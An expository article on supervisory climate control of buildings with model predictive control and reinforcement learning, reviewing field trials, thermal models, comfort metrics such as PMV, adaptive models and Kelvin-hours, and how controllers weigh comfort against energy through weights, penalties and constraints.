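# Objectives and occupant overrides in learned building climate control

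## How learned controllers run a building

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment controls the temperature, humidity and freshness of indoor air. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* that it causes about 15% of global greenhouse gas emissions and costs on the order of $1 trillion a year in energy. In most buildings the equipment follows fixed rules, such as heating to 20 °C from seven in the morning, letting the temperature drop at night, and starting a second chiller when the load passes some threshold. Over the past two decades, researchers and a few companies have tried to replace the higher-level rules with software that searches for the settings that score best on a written objective, for example low energy cost with a penalty for cold rooms. Model predictive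 control (MPC) plans ahead with a model of the building, while reinforcement learning (RL) learns from real or simulated experience which actions earn a high numerical reward.

### From sensor to compressor

Building control has layers, and the lowest consists of local loops, each of which holds one measured quantity at a target, called the setpoint. A thermostat that switches a furnace on below 20 °C is a local loop, and so is a circuit that opens a hot-water valve wider when the air leaving a duct gets too cool. Many loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which bases its corrections on the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. The supervisory controller sits above the loops. It chooses setpoints and schedules and leaves the valves, fans and compressors to the loops.

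Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, describe four ways RL could fit into this stack. It could tune a PID loop, replace the loop, work with MPC, or supply setpoints to the controllers below it. In field tests, both MPC and RL usually supply setpoints. Khabbazi and colleagues found that the controller adjusted setpoints rather than driving devices directly in 39 of 52 residential tests and 109 of 154 commercial ones.

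In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran an MPC controller and an RL controller for a month each in an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The house has a heat pump with electric resistance heating as backup. Every hour, the controller received the indoor temperature from a sensor in the return-air duct, the power the heating was drawing, and a forecast of outdoor temperature and sunshine. From these it planned heating power and indoor temperature for the next 24 hours, but it used only the first hour of the plan. It rounded the temperature planned for the end of that hour to the nearest half degree, the finest step the thermostat accepts, and sent the result to the thermostat as a setpoint. The manufacturer's own controls then adjusted compressor and fan speed to reach it.

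The supervisory controller planned power use in kilowatts but could only send temperature setpoints, and the heat pump's power draw sometimes differed considerably from the plan. The thermostat also relied on its own sensor, which was in a different place from the one in the duct. Mulayim and colleagues report that both mismatches added noise to the data the RL controller was learning from.

Large buildings use the same arrangement, with more measurements and commands. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) put an RL controller in charge of the chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning, at two commercial sites. Every five minutes, the controller read about 50 measurements and sent out 12 values, some setpoints and some on/off commands. The building management system, the central computer that normally runs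 the plant, checked each command for safety and could change it before passing it on.

### A one-resistance model of a house

To plan, a controller needs some account of how the building responds to heating. The simplest useful one treats the indoor air as a single lump that leaks heat to the outside through a single resistance:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

Here T is the indoor temperature and T_out is the outdoor temperature. R is the indoor-outdoor temperature difference, in degrees, that causes one kilowatt of heat loss, and C is the energy needed to warm the house by one degree. Q is all the heat entering the house from the heating system, the sun, people and appliances, and it is negative for cooling.

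For the Indiana house Mulayim and colleagues fitted R = 2.04 °C/kW and C = 6.5 kWh/°C. Suppose it is 20 °C inside and 0 °C outside. The house loses 20/2.04 = 9.8 kW, so holding 20 °C takes 9.8 kW of heat. With no heat at all for an hour, the temperature falls by roughly 9.8/6.5 = 1.5 °C, to 18.5 °C. With 6 kW it falls by about 0.6 °C. (The fitted model has one more term, for heat flowing between the air and the heavy parts of the building, and with that included the house cools somewhat more slowly.)

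The same arithmetic explains why planning ahead can help. The occupants' schedule set the temperature at 18 °C overnight and 20 °C from six in the morning. When it is 0 °C outside, warming the house by those two degrees in one hour takes 13 kWh, plus about 9 kWh to cover losses, so the heating must supply about 22 kW. Spreading the warming over four hours reduces this to 12 to 13 kW. A heat pump that cannot supply 22 kW falls back on resistance heating, which is much less efficient. On one cold day that Mulayim and colleagues examined, the house's ordinary controls switched on this backup heating three times, while MPC and RL each did so once on comparable days.

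### How MPC plans and how RL learns

An MPC controller has a model like the one above, forecasts of weather and other outside influences, an objective, and a list of limits. At each step, a solver searches for the sequence of actions over the coming hours that best meets the objective without breaking the limits. The controller carries out the first action, takes new measurements and solves the problem again, correcting for model and forecast errors at each step instead of letting them accumulate all day. In the field papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, most MPC controllers worked in steps of five minutes to an hour and planned two to 24 hours ahead. Two-thirds used linear models, mostly thermal circuits with one to three temperatures per zone.

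RL starts from experience. At each step the learning program, known as the agent, observes the state of the building, takes an action and receives a reward. Its aim is a high total over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Many algorithms estimate an action value, meaning the total that the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts well from then on. After every step the estimate moves a little toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Once the estimates are good, the agent can pick the action with the highest value, and it never has to forecast a temperature.

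However, to make good estimates the agent has to try different actions, including ones that currently look worse, and in an occupied building a failed trial can leave a bedroom cold. Data also arrive slowly. Luo and colleagues point out that a plant that records every five minutes yields only about 300 samples a day. The usual remedy is to train the agent in a simulator first. Khabbazi and colleagues write that all the RL field papers in their review did so, although Mulayim and colleagues list one of those papers, a 2016 test in Leuven, Belgium, as having learned purely online. But somebody has to build the simulator, and avoiding that kind of modeling work was a large part of RL's appeal.

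An agent can avoid this problem by learning a model from recorded data and planning with it, which makes RL much like MPC. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary "blurry", and their own two controllers illustrate this. Both used the same thermal circuit and solved a 24-hour planning problem every hour. The researchers fitted the MPC model once and then froze it. The RL controller got its starting values by imitating records of the existing heating control, and normally updated both its model and the weights in its internal objective every midnight. The updates did not always make the model more accurate. The controller still saved energy even though its parameter for solar heat drifted below zero, which meant that sunshine cooled the house in the model.

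Luo and colleagues had no simulator either. Their system trained neural networks on the plant's own records to predict energy use and violations of limits. At each decision it scored up to 100,000 candidate actions, discarded those with a predicted violation, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. This is close to planning. Conversely, Trane Technologies, the equipment maker that worked with them, has announced research on an MPC system that uses a neural network for forecasting. When judging a particular controller, it matters more which parts are learned and whether they keep changing after installation than what the controller is called.

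Whatever the method, people write the objective, and the optimizer has no other information about what they want. In the chiller plants, the reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute interval. Switching the plant off would have maximized that reward, but separate limits on temperatures, flows and equipment prevented it. Simulated contests need the same protection. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose simulator enforces minimum ventilation so that controllers cannot save energy by closing off all the air. People also have to choose the formula or temperature range that represents comfort, and how much weight it gets relative to energy.

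### Whose wishes, and who can step in

These choices are harder because the people in and around a building want different things. Occupants want a comfortable room. The owner pays for the equipment and often for the energy. Operators and maintenance staff have to answer complaints and keep the equipment working. The electricity utility may want less demand at peak hours and can ask buildings to change their electricity use, an arrangement called demand response.

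These wishes can conflict even when the technology works. In *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) describe five years of experiments by Austin Lin and Johanna Mathieu of the University of Michigan, who shifted the electricity use of commercial HVAC systems to help balance the grid. The shifting was technically feasible, but it conflicted with energy efficiency. Lin and Mathieu concluded that some of the parties might need compensation for extra energy use and equipment wear.

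An override is an occupant's manual change to a setting that the automatic controller chose, such as turning the thermostat up two degrees. In an operator takeover, plant staff or a local safety system returns the equipment from the learned controller to conventional control. Luo and colleagues worked with a building management system modified to switch between the agent's recommendations and its normal rules. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent also gives control back to the plant's rule-based program when none of its available actions is safe. An MPC trial in an office building in Berkeley, California, used a milder safeguard, a watchdog program that screened every setpoint before the rooftop units received it.

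Intervention by occupants or operators also has commercial consequences. Henze and colleagues report from a 2023 workshop of researchers and companies that it takes only a few occupant complaints or one frustrated operator to end a project, however good the savings look.

### How much of this runs in real buildings

Most of the research has not been tested in real buildings. Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 relevant papers on MPC and RL for HVAC, going back to 1997, and only about 4% of them reported field tests (90 on MPC and 16 on RL, with two counted under both). Those papers contain 206 tests. Of the 198 with a known duration, 82 lasted less than a week, and 110 of the 154 commercial tests controlled only part of a building. RL in homes has had the least field testing. Before the month-long test in Indiana, all the peer-reviewed residential field tests that Mulayim and colleagues knew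 of totaled 43 days.

Simulation is a reasonable way to test controllers because real buildings respond slowly, the weather never repeats, and mistakes affect the people inside. Blum, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies*, add that researchers had mostly tested each new algorithm on a building and against a baseline of their own choosing, which made results hard to compare. BOPTEST addresses this with a public set of detailed simulated buildings. A controller under test reads the simulated sensors, receives forecasts, and overwrites either setpoints or the signals to individual devices. The software then computes the same performance measures for every controller. IBPSA, the international building-simulation association behind the project, also hopes that such tests will let owners invest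 in new control strategies with less risk.

Simulators differ in how much of the control stack they contain. EnergyPlus, the US Department of Energy's free and widely used program, models the physics of walls and windows well. But it cannot take time steps shorter than a minute and does not model how pressure drives flow through ducts and pipes, so Blum and colleagues judge it unable to represent local loops explicitly. Partly for this reason, they built BOPTEST on the modeling language Modelica. TRNSYS, a commercial program, has had trouble reaching a solution when users simulate duct pressures and temperatures together. CityLearn is a benchmark for RL controllers that coordinate buildings with energy storage and solar panels. The people in any of these simulated buildings do only what a programmer has written for them, which limits what we can learn about overrides from simulation.

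The 4% figure describes research, not the market, and leaves out technical reports, white papers and products that nobody has written up. As far as Henze and colleagues know, Siemens stopped its work on MPC for commercial HVAC around 2016, Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019, and the start-ups that followed had not won a significant market share by late 2024. Labor is a large part of the problem. The Berkeley trial took ten person-months of engineering for two floors of one office building. Engineers there later programmed simple temperature schedules that imitated the MPC controller and kept much of its energy saving, which suggests that some of the benefit is possible without running an optimizer.

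Goldfeder and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that broad real-world adoption of learned controllers "remains elusive", mainly because a controller developed for one building rarely works in another. Their competition therefore scores each entry on six simulated buildings that the entrants have never seen. Trials at real sites take place only after the competition ends.

Vendors sound more confident. Honeywell has launched a platform whose software agents can coordinate actions across building systems autonomously, and a pilot is under way at an NVIDIA campus, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026) reports that R-Zero signed up 5.5 million square feet of buildings in about three months. However, that figure is floor area under contract, and the product the article describes finds and ranks possible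 savings rather than choosing setpoints.

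## What counts as comfort

A controller can weigh comfort against energy use only if comfort is expressed as a number. According to *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (2022), ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, defines thermal comfort as a state of mind that people judge for themselves. No sensor measures that, so engineers calculate a substitute, usually from temperature. The same room on the same day can count as comfortable under one common substitute and uncomfortable under another.

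### Setpoints, bands and Kelvin-hours

The simplest measure of discomfort is the difference between the indoor temperature and the setpoint, |T − T_set|, often squared. It requires only a thermometer and a setpoint schedule. But it penalizes every departure, including a few tenths of a degree that nobody would notice, and it is valid only if the setpoint is the temperature people want.

A comfort band removes the penalty for small departures from the setpoint. The score is the share of time the temperature spends outside the band. *CityLearn v2* (2024) counts the time steps in which the indoor temperature differs from the setpoint by more than a chosen margin, and also counts cold and hot discomfort separately.

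The limits of the comfort band are largely a matter of convention. *Intelligent Building Control Systems for Thermal Comfort and Energy-Efficiency* (2021) lists 21 to 23 °C for offices from CIBSE, the British institution of building services engineers, and 20 to 24.2 °C from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. It gives 21.5 to 24 °C for ASHRAE's Standard 55 and 21 to 26 °C for a Spanish royal decree. An office at 20.5 °C is comfortable by the OSHA figures but too cold by the other three. Reviews also disagree on what Standard 55 recommends. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report it as fixed values of 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer.

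The comfort band usually also depends on the time of day. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) simulates a house where the band is 21 to 24 °C when occupied and 15 to 30 °C when empty. If a real controller took occupancy from a fixed schedule, someone home sick on a workday could be in a 16 °C house without raising the discomfort score.

Counting time also treats a slightly cool room like a freezing one. For this reason Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, measure violations in Kelvin-hours (Kh), which combine how far the temperature is outside the band with how long it stays there. For one time step of Δt hours the score is

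v = max(0, T_low − T, T − T_high) × Δt

and the total is the sum over all steps. (A difference of one kelvin is the same as a difference of 1 °C.) Suppose the band starts at 20 °C. One room spends an hour at 18 °C, 2 K too cold, and another spends four hours at 19.5 °C, 0.5 K too cold.

| Room | Time outside band | Kelvin-hours | Squared violation × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C for 1 hour | 1 h | 2 Kh | 4 K²h |
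| 19.5 °C for 4 hours | 4 h | 2 Kh | 1 K²h |

The two rooms have the same total Kelvin-hours of violation, but the milder room spends four times as long outside the band. The colder room would probably still draw more complaints. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, found that people who make large thermostat overrides also make them sooner. Shi and Jones square the violation before summing it in their controller's objective, which ranks the colder room as worse.

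Kelvin-hour totals have no upper limit and grow with the length of the period measured. Carlucci, Pagliano and Sangalli warn in *Statistical analysis of the ranking capability of long-term thermal discomfort indices* that this makes the totals impractical for comparing buildings unless the periods match.

### PMV and PPD

Temperature is only part of what makes a person feel warm or cold. In 1970 the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger published a model with six inputs: air temperature, the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces (mean radiant temperature), air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. The model calculates the body's heat balance from these inputs and converts the result into a predicted mean vote (PMV), the average vote expected from a group of people on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). Fanger's data came from climate-chamber experiments with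 1,396 people, mostly of college age.

The predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) follows from PMV alone:

PPD = 100 − 95 exp(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

"Dissatisfied" here means a vote of at least 2 in either direction. The formula gives 5% dissatisfied at a PMV of 0, about 10% at ±0.5 and 26% at ±1. The international standard ISO 7730 recommends at most around 10% dissatisfied, according to RWTH Aachen University.

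*ThermoLLM* (2026), a study of HVAC control with a large language model, counts any PMV outside ±0.5 as a violation. An earlier study that it cites allowed ±0.7 and so reported fewer violations. *ThermoLLM* also sensibly reports the spread of PMV along with the average. For example, a rule-based controller in the study averaged −0.479 in January in Chicago, which is just inside the limit, but many occupied hours could still have been well outside it.

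Few buildings measure all six inputs. Clothing and activity are especially difficult because a controller has no routine way to detect them. The usual solution is to assume fixed values. For summer, Carlucci and colleagues take theirs from ISO 7730: an activity of 1.2 met (1 met is roughly the heat output of a person sitting still), clothing of 0.5 clo (a light summer outfit), air moving at 0.1 m/s, 50% humidity, and surfaces as warm as the air. Under these assumptions, only the air temperature can change the score.

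*On the Interaction between Personal Comfort Systems and Centralized HVAC Systems* (2017) gives simplified formulas that make this easy to check. Setting the air speed to 0.1 m/s reduces them to:

Winter: PMV = 0.25T − 5.61

Summer: PMV = 0.37T − 9.43

With clothing and activity held constant, 20 °C in winter gives a PMV of about −0.6 and a PPD of 13%. The PPD is 31% at 18 °C and reaches its minimum of 5% near 22.4 °C. It is therefore a curved penalty for distance from 22.4 °C and adds no information to the thermometer reading. Mulayim and colleagues also held clothing and activity constant when they computed PPD for the Indiana house.

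The guesses still matter because they determine the temperature at which predicted dissatisfaction is lowest. At 22 °C, the winter formula gives about 5% dissatisfied and the summer formula about 40%, presumably mostly because of clothing. A controller set for winter clothes when people have dressed for summer will target a temperature about 3 °C too low, even though its calculated PPD will be low.

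### How well PMV predicts real votes

*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) is the biggest test so far. It compares calculated PMV with occupants' actual votes in 56,771 records from an ASHRAE database of more than 50 field studies. PMV matched the vote 34% of the time and was off by an average of one point on the seven-point scale. In homes, it matched only 25% of the time.

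PMV's accuracy of 34% was better than the 14% expected from random guessing, but around 41% of the votes were "neutral", so always predicting "neutral" would have been more accurate. Cheung and colleagues also built a model that used only air temperature and got 43%. That score is less impressive than it looks, since the model predicted "neutral" for everything from 18 to 30 °C, but it still suggests that PMV's other five inputs added little in practice.

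PMV also predicted group averages poorly, which is a fairer test than individual votes because it was designed to predict the average of a group. For every point that PMV moved away from neutral, the average actual vote moved only 0.41. About three-quarters of the people in rooms that PMV rated cool or cold called the conditions acceptable, and a quarter of those in rooms it rated neutral called them unacceptable, compared with the 5% that PPD predicts. A controller that keeps PMV close to zero may therefore use energy to avoid temperatures that most people accept, and still leave many people dissatisfied.

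Cheung and colleagues can't tell how much of the error comes from PMV itself and how much comes from the estimated clothing and activity. I don't think this distinction makes PMV much more useful for building control, because a controller will usually have worse estimates than a research team on site. The PPD curve did better, predicting dissatisfaction well in offices in temperate climates when the researchers started from people's real votes instead of PMV.

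*Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* reports similar results from a Chinese database of 41,977 records, where PMV was 41.2% accurate in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% accurate in buildings running without heating or cooling. PMV is still widely used despite such results. ASHRAE dropped PPD from Standard 55 in 2017, but the 2025 edition of ISO 7730, cited in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026), has both PMV and PPD in its title.

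### The adaptive model

People dress for the weather, open windows and expect a warmer building in July than in January. Adaptive models capture this with surveys from real buildings instead of climate chambers. They estimate a neutral temperature, at which people on average feel neither warm nor cool, from the recent outdoor temperature:

American model: T_n = 0.31 T_out + 17.8

European model: T_n = 0.33 T_out + 18.8

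The American version uses the monthly mean outdoor temperature, and the European version uses a running average that gives recent days more weight. At 10 °C outdoors, the neutral temperature is 20.9 °C in the American version and 22.1 °C in the European one. At 28 °C, these rise to 26.5 and 28.0 °C. Each version has a comfort band around the neutral temperature, and the controller can count hours or Kelvin-hours outside it as before.

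Carlucci and colleagues show how much the choice of comfort model can matter. They simulated 54 versions of a five-story office building in Rome over a summer without mechanical cooling. For the same buildings and weather, an average of 70% of occupied hours fell outside the comfort range based on Fanger's model, compared with 40% for the European adaptive range.

The standards restrict the American adaptive model to naturally ventilated buildings and the European one to buildings without mechanical cooling, whereas many learned controllers run air conditioning. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues nevertheless cite energy savings of 30 to 50% from occupancy-driven thermostats based on adaptive principles, "even in air-conditioned buildings". People in such buildings have often come to expect a narrower range of temperatures, though they might adapt if the temperature followed the seasons.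 The model's formula has no input for these expectations, or for humidity, clothing or air movement on the day.

### Asking the occupants

Another option is to ask people directly. Kane and Sharma mention Comfy, a commercial product that uses live votes instead of PMV to choose setpoints in shared offices. They also warn against asking too often, because occupants have limited interest in the matter.

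A personal comfort model is meant to reduce how often people are asked about their comfort. It learns from one person's past votes, along with room temperature and sometimes data from a watch or ring. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) reports that such models outperform PMV by more than 30 to 50% in accuracy. However, Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, cite earlier research showing that a model needs 60 to 200 votes from each person.

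Hirsch and colleagues used Apple Watches to ask volunteers seven times a day for four weeks whether they would prefer to be cooler, warmer or unchanged. The final dataset covers 72 people. The team also reanalyzed six months of votes from 20 people in Singapore. In both datasets most answers were "no change", so a model can have high overall accuracy even if it misses the other answers. One person in Singapore answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. That person's model was right 97% of the time but missed all six requests for a different temperature, which are the votes a controller would need to act on.

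For the median person in Singapore, a personal model predicted 74% of votes correctly, but always predicting that person's most common answer got 70%. Much of the advantage over PMV may therefore come from learning that people are usually content. Hirsch and colleagues also used a score that gives "cooler", "warmer" and "no change" equal weight. The personal models scored 0.51 in Singapore and 0.41 in the new dataset, a modest improvement over the 0.33 expected from random guessing.

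For now, there seems to be no good substitute for collecting many votes from each person, even when a newcomer resembles earlier occupants. An earlier study reported that grouping occupants by personality or by voting pattern improved predictions, but in the replication the grouped models scored no better than blind guessing when all three answers counted equally. Collecting enough votes is slow, since even four weeks of questions produced an average of only seven votes per person for the rarest answer.

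### Where the sensor is and what it measures

All the temperature scores depend on where the sensor is mounted. A thermostat in a hallway measures the temperature there, which may differ from the temperature in the rooms people use. Even a sensor in the right room usually measures only the air, while people also exchange heat with windows and walls. For someone sitting out of the sun in fairly still air, the temperature that matters, called operative temperature, is roughly the average of the air and the surrounding surfaces. If the air is at 21 °C and the surfaces average 17 °C, the operative temperature is 19 °C. That is below a comfort band that starts at 20 °C, but a score based on the air sensor would count no discomfort.

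Conditions also vary within a room. In an experiment in *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025), a participant near the air outlet felt warmer than another with the same clothing and activity.

A temperature score also ignores humidity, as does PMV when humidity is fixed at 50%. Even the full PMV leaves out air quality, so neither score would stop a controller from saving energy by cutting ventilation. In a survey of two Norwegian non-residential buildings that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite, occupants rated poor air quality 9 out of 10 as a factor in comfort and uncomfortable temperature 8.

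BOPTEST scores air quality with a separate measure. IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation* defines it as the amount by which carbon dioxide exceeds a threshold, added up over time. A room 200 parts per million over the threshold for three hours contributes 600 ppm·h. Scoring air quality can change how people design a controller. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) describes a controller from a competition that did not score it. To test the controller in BOPTEST, the researchers added a minimum airflow during occupied hours and a control loop that adjusted outdoor air to hold carbon dioxide at 800 ppm. Carbon dioxide is mainly a sign of too little fresh air for the number of people present, so a good score doesn't rule out smoke or fumes.

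### Averaging over rooms, hours and people

BOPTEST adds up the Kelvin-hours in all zones (a zone is a room or group of rooms under common control) and divides by the number of zones. A building with ten zones gets the same result, 1 Kh per zone, whether one zone is 5 K too cold for two hours and the rest are fine, or every zone is 0.5 K too cold for two hours. People may well leave a room that is 5 K too cold, but perhaps nobody notices a difference of 0.5 K.

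Carlucci and colleagues studied some indices that have no rule for combining rooms, so they weighted each zone by its volume. This makes a big empty lobby count for more than a small crowded office. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications* argues that controllers in real buildings must keep every zone comfortable, not just the building on average. Shi and Jones do this by scoring each zone against its own limit.

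Adding up separate moments also misses drift, a gradual change in temperature. A room that goes from 21 °C in the morning to 24 °C in the afternoon can score zero Kelvin-hours with a 21 to 24 °C band. Preheating and precooling cause such drifts on purpose. ASHRAE's Standard 55 limits them separately, allowing a change of up to 2.2 °C within an hour and 3.3 °C within four hours. PMV doesn't account for drift either, because it assumes steady conditions. Kane and Sharma cite experiments in which people took about two hours to adapt fully to a new environment.

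Some evidence suggests that drift matters a lot. *Improved long-term thermal comfort indices for continuous monitoring* compared 59 comfort indices with the long-term satisfaction of people in four air-conditioned offices in Sydney. Most indices based on PMV and PPD correlated only weakly with satisfaction. Among the indices from existing standards, time outside a temperature range had the strongest correlation, at −0.63. A new index, which counts how often the temperature range within a day exceeds a threshold, had the strongest correlation overall, at −0.8. Four buildings are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers selected the best index from a long list. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with controllers that use the whole width of the band every day to save energy.

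People in the same room can also differ in what they find comfortable. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* tested three ways of combining the PMVs of people with different clothing and activity into one target. In one scenario, a warmer room left two participants neutral and made two others feel slightly warm or warm. None of the methods averaged more than 70% neutral votes. If "slightly cool" and "slightly warm" also count as comfortable, all three exceeded 86.5%, and the best reached 98.4%. Which measure is fairer depends on the person, since some people prefer to be slightly warm or slightly cool.

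## Trading comfort against energy: weights, constraints and budgets

Discomfort is measured in Kelvin-hours and energy in kilowatt-hours, so a controller can't trade one for the other until somebody sets a relative weight or a limit. Researchers do this in four main ways. They give discomfort a fixed weight, forbid it, let the training program adjust the weight until discomfort falls to a chosen level, or set a discomfort budget and widen or narrow the comfort band as the controller uses up the budget. The choice determines which number a resident, owner or engineer has to pick, and how easily that person can foresee the result.

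### A fixed price on discomfort

The simplest method adds the two quantities together, with a weight on discomfort:

minimize Σ (E_t + w v_t)

The objective is the sum of E_t + w·v_t over all time steps, where E_t is the energy used in time step t, in kWh, and v_t is the violation of the comfort band, in kelvin-hours (Kh). The weight w, in kWh per Kh, sets how much extra energy is worth using to avoid one Kh of violation. An RL agent receives −(E_t + w·v_t) as its reward. Many objectives also have a term for equipment wear. A person has to specify the comfort band and w.

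Suppose keeping a house inside its comfort band this evening takes 5 kWh, while leaving the heating off uses no energy but adds 6 Kh of violation. Heating scores 5 and not heating scores 6w, so they are equal at w = 5/6, about 0.83 kWh per Kh. A controller that minimizes this score leaves the heating off at w = 0.8, where not heating scores 4.8, and turns it on at w = 0.9, where not heating scores 5.4.

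The threshold also depends on the equipment. If the heat pump breaks down and resistance heating needs 15 kWh to supply the same heat, the threshold rises to 2.5 kWh per Kh. A weight of 1 would keep the house warm with the heat pump but leave it cold with resistance heating, even though the residents' preferences haven't changed.

Published weights are often harder to interpret than this because they have no physical unit. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, used the standard reward of Sinergym, an open-source program that connects RL agents to EnergyPlus:

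r = −ω λ_P P − (1 − ω) λ_C D

P is the power demand in watts and D is the number of degrees outside the comfort band. The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and the scaling factors λ_P and λ_C bring the two terms to a similar size. Whether the default of ω = 0.5 balances energy and comfort evenly depends on the scaling. If equipment draws 3,000 W while the room is 1 °C too cold, P is 3,000 and D is 1. With both factors at 1, discomfort would hardly affect the reward. Changing λ_P to 1/3,000 and leaving λ_C at 1 would make the two terms equal without changing ω. Manjavacas and colleagues chose their factors empirically and acknowledge that this may make the reward slightly inaccurate.

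They also tested comfort weights of 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the total in a simulated five-zone office and a simulated two-room data center, each in three climates. More weight on comfort generally meant fewer violations, with the biggest improvement between 25 and 50%. In two of the six combinations of building and climate, 100% gave slightly worse comfort than 75%. The team also tried 95, 97 and 99% for the office in the hot climate, found only tiny differences, and concluded that the agent had reached a physical limit. Improving comfort took hardly any extra power in the office in the cool climate, but took more in the data center.

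There is little agreement on how to write such rewards. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 review by E. Togashi that found 68 different reward structures in 79 RL studies, with weights chosen by trial. Energy savings are therefore hard to compare between papers, since a controller can always save more by leaving rooms colder.

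Researchers have long complained that the weight is hard to choose. In *Building HVAC Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning via Neural Network Based Model Approximation*, Zhang and Kannan (2019) wrote that RL without a model cannot handle constraints directly, so designers have to include them in the reward and tune the weight carefully for each problem. In *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, Sanchez and Cai (2025) still described performance as very sensitive to the penalty factor.

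One response is to let the weight follow the weather. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, multiply their comfort reward by α and their energy reward by 1 − α, where

α = 1 / (1 + exp(β(|T_out − T_ref| − 17.5)))

T_ref is the middle of the comfort band when people are present, and β is −1 in winter and 1 in summer. With a winter reference of 22.5 °C, the comfort reward gets less than 1% of the weight when it is 10 °C outside, half at 5 °C and over 99% at 0 °C. The energy reward is also higher when the room is inside the band, so comfort always affects the total reward. In two BOPTEST buildings, this controller outperformed a rule-based controller, and in the heating test it came close to MPC.

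But someone must still choose the formula's threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at 17.5 °C from data. The formula can also go wrong in conditions nobody tested. As published, the summer version reduces the weight on comfort to one half when it is 40 °C outside, although they write that comfort gains weight as the weather gets hotter. This may be a misprint. The cooling test used October weather from near Denver, which is unlikely to have exposed the problem.

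### Hard limits and the exact penalty

A hard constraint removes the price from the problem:

minimize Σ E_t, subject to v_t = 0 at every step

When comfort is a constraint, a person specifies only the comfort band, but the controller sometimes can't keep the temperature within it. If somebody has left a window open and the room is already too cold, no plan satisfies the constraint at the next step, and a solver that strictly enforces it will find no plan. MPC designers therefore usually let the temperature leave the band by an amount s, called slack, and add a penalty ρs to the objective.

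This brings back the weighted sum, with ρ in place of w, but a large enough penalty gives the same plan as the hard constraint, provided some plan can meet that constraint. Engineers call this an exact penalty. The threshold is the constraint's shadow price, the extra energy needed to remove the last unit of violation. When ρ is above it, the penalty for any violation exceeds the energy saved. If no plan can meet the constraint, the solution approaches the smallest possible violation as ρ grows. In the evening example, where the only choice was heating or not heating, any penalty above 0.83 kWh per Kh gives the same decision.

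For a finite weight ρ to keep the controller inside the comfort band, the penalty has to grow in proportion to the violation. Suppose each kelvin of violation saves p kWh. With a linear penalty, a violation of s kelvin changes the score by (ρ − p)s, which is lowest at s = 0 whenever ρ is greater than p. With a squared penalty, the change is ρs² − ps, which is lowest at s = p/(2ρ). For p = 1 and ρ = 5, the controller therefore aims for 0.1 K outside the band. Increasing ρ shrinks this violation but never eliminates it.

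*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties with hard constraints in the simulator of the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition that tests controllers on unseen buildings. The competition's score weights comfort at 0.6 and energy cost and carbon at 0.2 each. The researchers built two MPC controllers that differed only in how they treated the comfort band, and ran them on 30 training scenarios.

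With a penalty of 10,000 watts per kelvin in each zone, the score was within 0.2% of the hard constraint's. A penalty of 3,000 reduced energy and carbon by 3% but made the comfort loss six times as large. At 1,000, the controller did almost nothing to maintain comfort, and its score was about 17 times as bad.

These runs also give an estimate of the shadow price. Lowering the penalty from 10,000 to 3,000 added 1.47 units of comfort loss and saved 0.22 units of weighted energy and carbon, or 0.15 per unit of comfort lost. The competition weights a unit of comfort at 0.6, about four times that saving, so holding the band is the right policy there. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with a comfort weight below about 0.15, a well-chosen penalty beat the hard constraint, by 28% at the lowest weight they tried. Choosing a hard constraint therefore also means judging that comfort inside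 the band is worth any amount of energy and carbon.

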